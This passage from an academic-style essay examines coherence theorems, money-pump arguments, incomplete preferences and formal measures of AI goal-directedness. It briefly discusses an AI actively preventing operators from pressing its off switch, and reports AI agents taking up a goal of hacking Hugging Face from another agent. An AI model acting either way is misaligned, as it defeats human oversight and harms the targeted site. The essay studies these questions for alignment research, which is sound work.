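The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems*, and argues that no other theorem shows that avoiding sure losses forces an agent to obey the axioms. The representation theorems don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments don't restrict preferences, and neither does Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions must behave like probabilities. Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake back to Omohundro, who overlooked completeness and so treated a ranking without cycles as if it covered every pair of options.

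Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they rest on assumptions that someone could reject. Completeness is the most important of these because Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for transitivity and independence, though his argument against cycles doesn't depend on it.

### Gaps in a ranking

Consider again the person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg with a dollar less in her pocket, and B the album. She prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between B and either of them. She owns the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end with A⁻ when she could have kept A.

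But she can also refuse the dealer's first offer and keep the egg, or accept it and then keep the album, without going against her preferences. The candidate with cyclic preferences had no such freedom, because her preferences determined which offer to take at each step. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" only if the agent must go along with it at every step.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it ranks strictly below one it turned down earlier. Following this rule removes even the possibility of loss. If the owner has given up the egg for the album, she can't then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

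The rule also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses. It could do so only if she had turned down some option X and now faced a choice between Y, which the rule forbids because it is worse than X, and Z, which the rule allows but which she ranks below Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so with foresight she would have taken X when she had the chance.

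Gustafsson would reject the rule. He assumes a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the owner holds the album, the egg without a fee is gone, and he considers it a sunk cost. If so, she does nothing irrational by swapping the album for A⁻, and he concludes that her mistake was to give up the egg in the first place. He then designs a series of offers that takes advantage of this caution. The owner holds the egg and knows all the offers in advance, and the series again ends as soon as she accepts one:

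1. She can keep the egg and pay $1.
2. If she refuses, she can keep the egg and pay $2.
3. If she refuses again, she can have the album.
4. If she refuses that, she can have the album and pay $1, or walk away with the egg for free.

Assume that a difference of a dollar or two never makes her prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. She might then accept or refuse the last offer. So refusing the free album risks leaving her with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. If she is cautious, she takes the album. When the dealer asks for $2, she is therefore choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album. She doesn't rank these, so she might choose either. When he asks for $1, refusing risks leaving her with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she pays the dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free.

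This money pump is forcing only for an agent who ignores what she has refused. An owner who follows Thornley's rule knows that she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and won't pay for the album after refusing it for free. If she refuses the $1 fee, she can therefore end up only with the egg or the album, so there is no risk she needs to pay to avoid.

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it requires us to ignore options we gave up. But the argument about AI is a prediction. To support it, someone would have to show that advanced agents will ignore their own histories, even when remembering them is easy and prevents losses. Gustafsson's principle gives no reason to expect this.

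### Rules that avoid every loss

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves several theorems about agents that use a rule of this kind. The agents' preferences may have gaps and need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle of "at least as good as" in which one of the steps is a strict preference. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at the time and picks any of them that was not previously strictly worse than another.

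If the agent knows what offers are coming, it never ends up with something worse than it could have had under another plan. Petersen extends this result to uncertain cases. For an agent that makes a new plan at each step, the result holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For an agent that reasons backwards from its predicted later choices, the result holds without that condition. But backward reasoning doesn't guarantee the result without the part of the rule that refers to the past, which relies on memory.

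In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps would do better, by its own preferences, if it filled them. Suppose an agent receives random offers and swaps only when it strictly prefers what it is offered. It refuses the album when it holds A⁻ and refuses A when it holds the album, so it can get stuck with A⁻. It could instead commit in advance to accepting the album for A⁻ with some probability, and A for the album with some other probability. Raising the first probability makes it end with the album more often, and raising the second makes it end with the album less often. With the right balance, it ends with the album exactly as often as before, but with A more often and A⁻ less often, which it prefers.

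The two admit several weaknesses in the argument. Their agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it makes commitments, which is odd. If the agent also valued items by what it could later swap them for, those values would change over time, and it would have to commit itself to a whole policy.

Petersen's agent chooses among whole plans from the start, so it can avoid a dominated plan without repairing its preferences. Wentworth objects, in a comment on Petersen's essay, that this makes little difference, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that the agent's preferences also allowed other plans. For example, a mule that can't rank hay against water has to walk towards one of them, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it could have walked towards the other.

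How much this matters depends on why we care about the gaps. Thornley hopes to use them to build an AI that doesn't resist shutdown. The AI would have no preference between some outcomes in which people press its off switch and others in which they don't. Wentworth worries that such an AI would pick a plan in which nobody presses the switch, even though it might have picked another, and then actively prevent its operators from pressing it.

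Petersen also considers trades that the agent had not imagined. If these add no new outcomes, they don't further restrict its choices between unranked outcomes. New outcomes can force it to favour one unranked option over another, but this effect is limited if comparability and preference are both transitive. The outcomes then fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups. It can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. The versions of the egg form one group for the owner, who can therefore always choose freely between at least two outcomes, because the versions of the album form another.

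### Would advanced agents avoid every loss?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument about AI without relying on gaps. He even suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he treats preferences as dispositions to choose and only wants to predict behaviour. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, takes a view closer to Thornley's and interprets Gustafsson as showing at most that agents with gaps may pursue dominated strategies, not that they must.

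Bales's first objection concerns continuity. Suppose a robot violates it by always choosing a slow delivery over any gamble between a fast one and a lost parcel, however small the chance of loss. If the robot also prefers a fast delivery costing one credit to a free slow one, then by transitivity it prefers paying one credit for a certain fast delivery to getting a free one with any risk of loss. It will therefore pay the credit to remove a risk of 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.0001 per cent. This may be a strange use of credits, but it isn't a sure loss, because each payment removes a real risk. No one has found a better exploitation argument for continuity.

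Bales also doubts that advanced agents will avoid every exploitable pattern. A three-person board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's ranking is consistent. Many company boards vote this way despite fierce competition between companies. Bales offers this only as a suggestive example, but it fits his main claim that immunity to exploitation has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than people assume.

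The benefits of satisfying the axioms are small because a money pump works only for someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Such a person could often lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against that.

Making an agent coherent takes computation, and maximising expected utility exactly is intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. It also takes effort that developers could spend on making the agent better at something else. And an AI that builds its own successor might not want to correct its cyclic preferences in the successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor consistent by having the successor prefer A to C instead. The successor will sometimes pay to move from C to A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse.

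Barrington describes agents for which selection might not favour maximisation. These agents refuse to violate certain duties for any amount of other value, but they accept very small risks of doing so. Suppose one such agent points a revolver at a woman, knowing that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing kills her but saves many other people. If not, firing only frightens her. The agent may fire, because a 1 per cent risk of killing her is small enough to disregard and firing might save many lives. Yet it would not fire if it knew whether the loaded chamber was next, whichever way that turned out, so it violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

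A series of choices could lead this agent to a worse outcome. Barrington replies that the agent doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone, so a worse outcome need not be a loss by its own standards. If its trainers penalise it for taking forbidden risks even when they turn out well, it has no incentive to become an expected-utility maximiser. The claim that training will remove all departures from expected utility therefore assumes that rewards depend only on outcomes.

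Bales retains a weaker conclusion. He expects concerns about exploitation to push advanced AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, most of all in situations it meets often and where others are likely to exploit it. He adds that this would let us predict little unless we also knew something about what the AI values.

### A pressure towards coherence

Some readers of Thornley's essay objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Arbital uses the term for any theorem on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way, or else it pays some penalty. Theorems like that certainly exist. For example, let $m(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$, with a negative number if it would have to receive money instead. Suppose that no round trip has a positive total. Then

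$$m(x,y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ m(y,z) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m(z,x) < 0,$$

because otherwise the agent would pay to go from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$. An agent that can't be pumped for money therefore has no cycles of this kind.

Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes that the agent has an exact price for every move, which excludes gaps in its preferences. The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether writers who cited "coherence theorems" had overlooked completeness or were taking it for granted, as people often do when they summarise a theorem in words. Either way, the argument about AI needs a separate reason to expect complete preferences.

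AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a pressure towards coherence that may be too weak to matter in many cases. She suggests that roughly four conditions must hold for the risk of loss to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is spread across many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond by becoming more coherent, rather than by deciding that the loss is fine because each trade was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences.

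Grace also considers what an agent would be like after reforming its preferences. If an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, she thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to acquire some bizarre new goal. It would then want much the same things and waste less. That seems plausible, but she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to reform is.

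An agent's makers may also push it towards complete preferences without considering money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally align AI systems using comparisons in which people must pick one of two options and can't answer that they are unable to compare them. Someone with no preference between the egg and the album still has to choose, and may choose differently each time. A system that assumes she has a single scale of value will then treat her inconsistent choices as the mistakes of an imperfectly rational person, when they actually come from a gap in her preferences.

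## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility

Every possible agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if we don't limit what its utility can depend on. So even if the argument that every sufficiently advanced AI agent can be represented this way succeeded, we would learn nothing about what such agents do without also setting a limit.

The proof is short. Take any policy $\pi$, and let a history be the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Give each history $h$ the utility

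$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ might select at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ produces a history with utility 1 however the world responds to its actions. No policy can have an expected utility above 1, so $\pi$ is optimal.

A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches for as long as it runs and 0 to all others. This function gives it no reason to protect its power supply, because a history in which its battery dies after a minute also has utility 1, provided it twitched until then. A robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible would have such a reason.

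In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this kind of construction against the argument about advanced AI. He points out that people fear expected utility maximisers because they imagine agents that pursue goals. But the twitching robot also maximises expected utility, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit them. So the fact that some utility function describes an agent doesn't show that the agent pursues goals. AI Impacts, which argues that there is a pressure towards coherence, also accepts that a coherent agent could show any history of behaviour.

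Shah adds that intelligence doesn't guarantee that a utility maximiser is goal-directed. The robot could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but the axioms don't rule it out. He makes an exception for agents that explicitly store a utility function and maximise it. A stored function has to be fairly simple, and he expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

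The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains how an agent ranks lotteries once someone has specified the outcomes. But if the outcomes are whole histories and the world is deterministic, an observer sees only that the agent chose one history over the others, and any utility function that ranks that history first fits the choice.

### Who chooses the outcomes

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that problems arise when we move from preferences to behaviour. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, over mutually exclusive outcomes. The argument about AI concerns what agents do over time, so it needs a new definition of coherence. Ngo considers two definitions. One treats an outcome as the state of the world at one instant, and the other treats it as the course of the world from beginning to end.

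He applies both definitions of an outcome to a version of Omohundro's taxi example, in which a traveller pays $50 for each of the three legs of a round trip from San Francisco. If outcomes are whole courses of the world, she may like round trips. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, and she could have stayed where she was, she has paid $150 to end up in the same state.

But her state has changed slightly. She is older and remembers the journey. If these differences count, her choices never conflict, because she never faces the same options twice.

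The delivery robot that traded its way around three routes shows how little detail it takes to remove a cycle. Suppose it starts with the bridge slot and ten credits. After each swap it has:

- the towpath slot and nine credits;
- the high street slot and eight credits;
- the bridge slot and seven credits.

Counting the start, there are four different outcomes, and utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fit all three swaps. We can fault the swaps only by assuming that the robot prefers the bridge slot with ten credits to the same slot with seven, which is plausible but is still an assumption about what the robot wants. Even then, someone could treat a bridge slot that the robot has always held as a different outcome from one that it has swapped away and recovered.

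People usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though only accepting the second offer leaves the person with both an ice cream and the memory of refusing one. But no axiom rules out caring about that memory. Ngo concludes that behaviour can be incoherent only relative to a description of outcomes, and that in practice observers describe outcomes by the features that people consider important.

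Snapshots also exclude some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants someone to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, since the records may be lost or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he played the rest. Ngo thinks that most people care about the course of events in this way, at least when they follow moral rules. He recommends giving up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and using the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. (He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

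I think the strongest candidate for choosing the description is whoever trains the agent.

If a robot's trainers grade it only on where the parcel ends up and how many credits remain, those are the outcomes that matter, and training will tend to remove the cycle. This is a reason to expect a particular kind of coherence, but it comes from how people train the robot rather than from a theorem.

### What utility may depend on

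Any restriction on the utility function still allows a function that gives everything the same value, and every policy is optimal for it. A restriction has content when there is some behaviour that no allowed function makes strictly better than the alternatives. The table compares four restrictions, each stricter than the one before. If there is a deadline, the state includes the time remaining.

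| Utility depends on | What can't be strictly best |
|---|---|
| The whole history | Nothing, if the policy is not random |
| Each state and the action taken there, added up over time | Acting differently on two visits to the same state |
| Each state visited, added up over time | Also, favouring one of two actions that have the same effect |
| The final state only | Also, favouring one of two routes to the same final state |

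With utility over states and actions, we can rationalise any policy that depends only on the current state by rewarding whatever action it takes there. If a robot turns left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second, such a utility can make the two turns equally good, but it can't make alternating between them the only optimal behaviour. If the state includes a record of past visits, we can reward the alternation directly.

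### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) has the strictest limit in the table. It uses a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the state. The process is deterministic, so the current state and action determine the next state. The policy can depend only on the time and the current state, and only the state at a final time $T$ has value.

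The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value, and that these are the policies whose choices conflict in a way that links all the final states together.

To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. The value of a state $S$ at time $t$ is the best value the agent can still reach:

$$V(S,t) = \max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V(S',t+1).$$

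An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can move to either $A$ or $B$ from two different states, and the policy picks $A$ from one and $B$ from the other. If the policy is optimal, $A$ and $B$ must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Each such pair of choices therefore gives an equation between the values of two final states. If the equations connect every final state, all the values are equal. Otherwise, the final states fall into several groups, and we can rank the groups so that the policy is optimal for values that are not all equal.

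Suppose the twitching robot stands in a depot with three bays and could drive to any bay at each step, but only twitches on the spot. When it starts in bay 1, it passes up bays 2 and 3, so bay 1 must be at least as good as they are. The same reasoning applies when it starts in bay 2 or bay 3, so all three must be equally good. The robot maximises a utility over histories, but no preference about where it ends up explains its twitching.

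According to Wentworth and Lorell, people who object that any system maximises some utility have usually misunderstood coherence, which concerns utility over something specific. They make an exception for Shah, who knew this and was making a different point. Their theorem requires that there be no earlier rewards, because any policy can be made optimal if those rewards are chosen freely. So the two sides can agree on the mathematics, and Shah can still ask why an advanced agent would care mainly about distant outcomes.

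The theorem involves no trades or adversaries, and it extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. But it involves no uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say the proof fails completely if the agent can't see the current state, as is normal for a robot with a camera.

### Counting reward functions

Another approach is to allow many reward functions and ask how many of them a policy suits. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* proposed this as a measure of coherence, and Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, develop it under the name of goal-directedness. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws it directly, with every policy equally likely. The other draws a reward between −1 and 1 for each transition between states, and then draws a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The score of a policy $\pi_0$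 is

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{draw rewards first})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{draw a policy directly})}.$$

A small case shows how this works. A robot can be at the depot or the clinic, and at each step it either stays or drives to the other place. It has four policies, so a direct draw gives each a probability of 1/4. Suppose an optimal policy is one with the highest average reward over a very long run. The results are:

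| Policy | Probability if we draw rewards first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the depot and stay | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Go to the clinic and stay | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Drive back and forth forever | 14/48 | 1.17 |
| Stay wherever it starts | 0 | 0 |

Staying wherever the agent starts is optimal only if the two places give exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero. Driving back and forth scores above 1 because the drives can have high rewards. If we assign rewards only to places, driving back and forth also scores 0, because its average reward can't exceed the reward for staying at the better place. The score therefore still depends on what we allow the agent to be rewarded for.

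In larger cases, Xu and Rivera can't calculate the score directly, so they generate policies by both methods and train a classifier to estimate the probability $q$ that a policy was generated from the rewards. If they generate equally many policies by each method, the score is $q/(1-q)$, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

They tried this on 10,000 random deterministic environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay in its current state. They usually rewarded only some transitions, since they regard sparse rewards as simpler goals. The best clue that a policy had not come from rewards was that it stayed in the same state forever. Policies that passed through states with many exits were more likely to have come from rewards. This fits the idea that agents with goals keep their options open.

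The classifier could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. The method also has little signal to use in environments where actions lead to random states. When Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for one such environment, no optimal policy came up more than three times, so policies that were optimal for randomly drawn rewards looked much like policies drawn directly.

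They also fine-tuned three versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring them on one random token, ten random tokens or all the tokens of each text. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations correctly ordered the three versions by how sparse their training signal was, even on a different set of problems. Detecting this sparsity is different from detecting a goal.

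### Goals and planning errors

All these tests assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, the robot that stays in whichever bay it starts in might want to be in bay 1 but be too bad at planning to get there.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem by splitting an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ wants to find the pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

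Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Observing more of the agent's behaviour doesn't help identify its reward function, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They show that three absurd pairs are always close to the simplest:

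- an agent with no goals, whose planner produces $\pi$ regardless;
- an agent that gets a reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and always takes the largest immediate reward;
- an agent that gets a penalty for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and always takes the largest immediate penalty.

Any pair that generates $\pi$ must contain enough information to compute it, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into one of these three. The result assumes a programming language in which those few lines are short.

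Reversing both an agent's goal and the quality of its planning also leaves its behaviour unchanged. A courier who wants to deliver parcels and plans fairly well acts exactly like one who wants to lose them and plans correspondingly badly. The two descriptions are about equally complex, so simplicity gives little reason to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description has to include the fact that this is a mistake, which can't be read from the policy alone. It also has to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

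This part of the argument is weaker. A description can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if the behaviour comes from goals and a planner. A similar argument would count against finding the laws of physics by looking for simple theories, since we could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. The reversed courier is harder to dismiss, because the two descriptions differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

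People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that an AI system would need some too in order to learn people's goals from their behaviour.

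## Definitions of agency based on behaviour

People often work out a system's goals by treating it as rational and checking whether their predictions come true. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. In the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, with no contradictory beliefs, and lowers the standard where he has to. On his view, any system whose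 behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, clams and even thermostats. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is more demanding. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different cues, and mentioning its goal shows what those movements have in common, which a description of its physiology probably wouldn't. But a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so mentioning a goal adds nothing.

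Levine finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of them adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave it to them. But mathematicians still have no settled definition of goals and beliefs. Three attempts at a partial definition start from behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent, given a record of what it has observed and done. The observer works out how probable the recorded actions would be under two hypotheses. One is that the system is a device, which follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". The other is that it is an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it.

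Each hypothesis averages over many possible devices or goals. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the device and agent hypotheses give to the recorded actions. If the observer starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Suppose the agent hypothesis gives each of ten moves a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gives each a probability of 0.5. The record is then $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, and the formula gives 0.997. The calculation resembles Xu and Rivera's score but needs only a record of behaviour, not a whole policy.

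Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents try to reach one of the balloons and make mistakes at some unknown rate. Their devices react only to their own last move and what is directly in front of them. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each record, so lower numbers mean better explanations, and a difference of one means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

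| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow path also favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule explains the route badly. A reactive rule predicts the fourth system's moves well, and none of the four goals does. An observer whose list of goals included avoiding walls might come to a different conclusion.

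Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who allows for every device a computer program could describe, and gives less weight to longer programs. This creates a difficulty, because a program can contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed amount of extra code, however long the record is. The observer could also penalise slow programs, since planning takes time. But if only devices are penalised for planning time, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, and describe it as a subjective probability.

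This test assumes a lot of coherence. Each hypothetical agent has a single utility function, updates any uncertain beliefs by Bayes's rule, and takes an action with the highest expected utility except when it makes a random mistake.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares goals with chance instead of with a list of devices. Its inputs are a policy, a utility function and an environment in which we can try out other policies. MEG measures how much better we can predict the policy by assuming that it pursues this utility function than by guessing at random.

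An agent can pursue a goal without being very good at it. So for each achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This lets them avoid assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the policy takes each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,EU(a)}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

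If $\pi_\beta$ is this noisy maximiser, the score of a policy $\pi$ in a Markov decision process is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken there and $|A_t|$ is the number of actions available. The maximum also covers negative and infinite values of $\beta$.

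Suppose our delivery robot reaches a junction where one road leads to the clinic and the other to the depot. The clinic has utility 1 and the depot 0. If the robot takes the road to the clinic 90 per cent of the time, the noisy maximiser that predicts it best also does so 90 per cent of the time, which requires $\beta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

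A robot that goes to the clinic half the time scores 0, and one that always goes there scores 1. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because more decisions give more chances to see evidence of a goal.

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged, so a robot that goes to the clinic 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.53. By this measure, a courier who reliably loses parcels is as goal-directed towards delivering them as one who reliably delivers them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

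If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. The class must not be too broad. If the utility could depend on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because any behaviour maximises some utility over its own actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. For the environment's actual reward, the best policy scored 37.8 (in natural logarithms), and a policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time scored 2.4.

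This large drop probably occurs because the measure models an agent as a noisy maximiser, which makes fewer mistakes where they would lose more utility. The second policy was just as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. A search over other utility functions found one that predicted the second policy much better, with a score of 26.1.

Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score of the best policy for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better. The search found one that scored 35.4.

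MEG also assumes a single utility function, so it can detect some kinds of incoherence. Suppose we offer the robot with cyclic preferences each pair of its three routes equally often, and it always follows those preferences. For any utility function over routes, the three differences in utility around the cycle add to zero. If a noisy maximiser predicts one of the robot's choices better than chance, it must therefore predict another worse than chance, and on the logarithmic scale the gains never exceed the losses. So the robot scores 0, the same as if it tossed a coin each time, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It would score 1 bit per choice if its preferences were consistent, or if we let utility depend on the pair on offer as well as the route chosen.

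### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau and colleagues' test can mistake an accident for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe. It behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper adds that the test has little behaviour to assess when a system makes only one choice between two options, since no goal could make such a short description of its behaviour any shorter.

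"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test for this, we need a list of variables and the results of experiments that change both the variables and their mechanisms, which are the rules by which each variable depends on its causes. The test produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of these belong to the same agent.

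In their example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, left becomes better. The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for instance over many trials.

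The procedure has three steps:

1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to whatever responds directly. The mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms for both the ice and the cheese.
2. Find the changes that matter to the system for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It does respond to where the cheese is, unless its choices stop having any effect. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule "terminal".
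3. Label the variable at the start of each terminal arrow a utility and the one at the end a decision. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because if we replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, a policy that has finished training usually isn't an agent, but the training process is.

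Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility after every possible change and that agents break ties in a fixed way. The proof assumes even more coherence than the other two tests do, but the basic idea needs much less coherence. If we swapped the buttons that book the bridge and the towpath, the robot with cyclic preferences could adapt by learning to press different ones.

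MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we described the mouse with the same causal structure but called no variable a mechanism, the procedure would find no agent. MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG measures behaviour only in situations that usually arise under a policy, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. They suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish real goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour.

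### A system with two goals

Orseau and colleagues included a system that heads for the magenta balloon but turns before reaching it and goes to the green one. If agents can have only one goal, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1 and the device hypothesis 64.5 (lower is better), which favours a device by about a trillion to one. If agents may switch goals, the agent hypothesis scores 30.3, which favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one.

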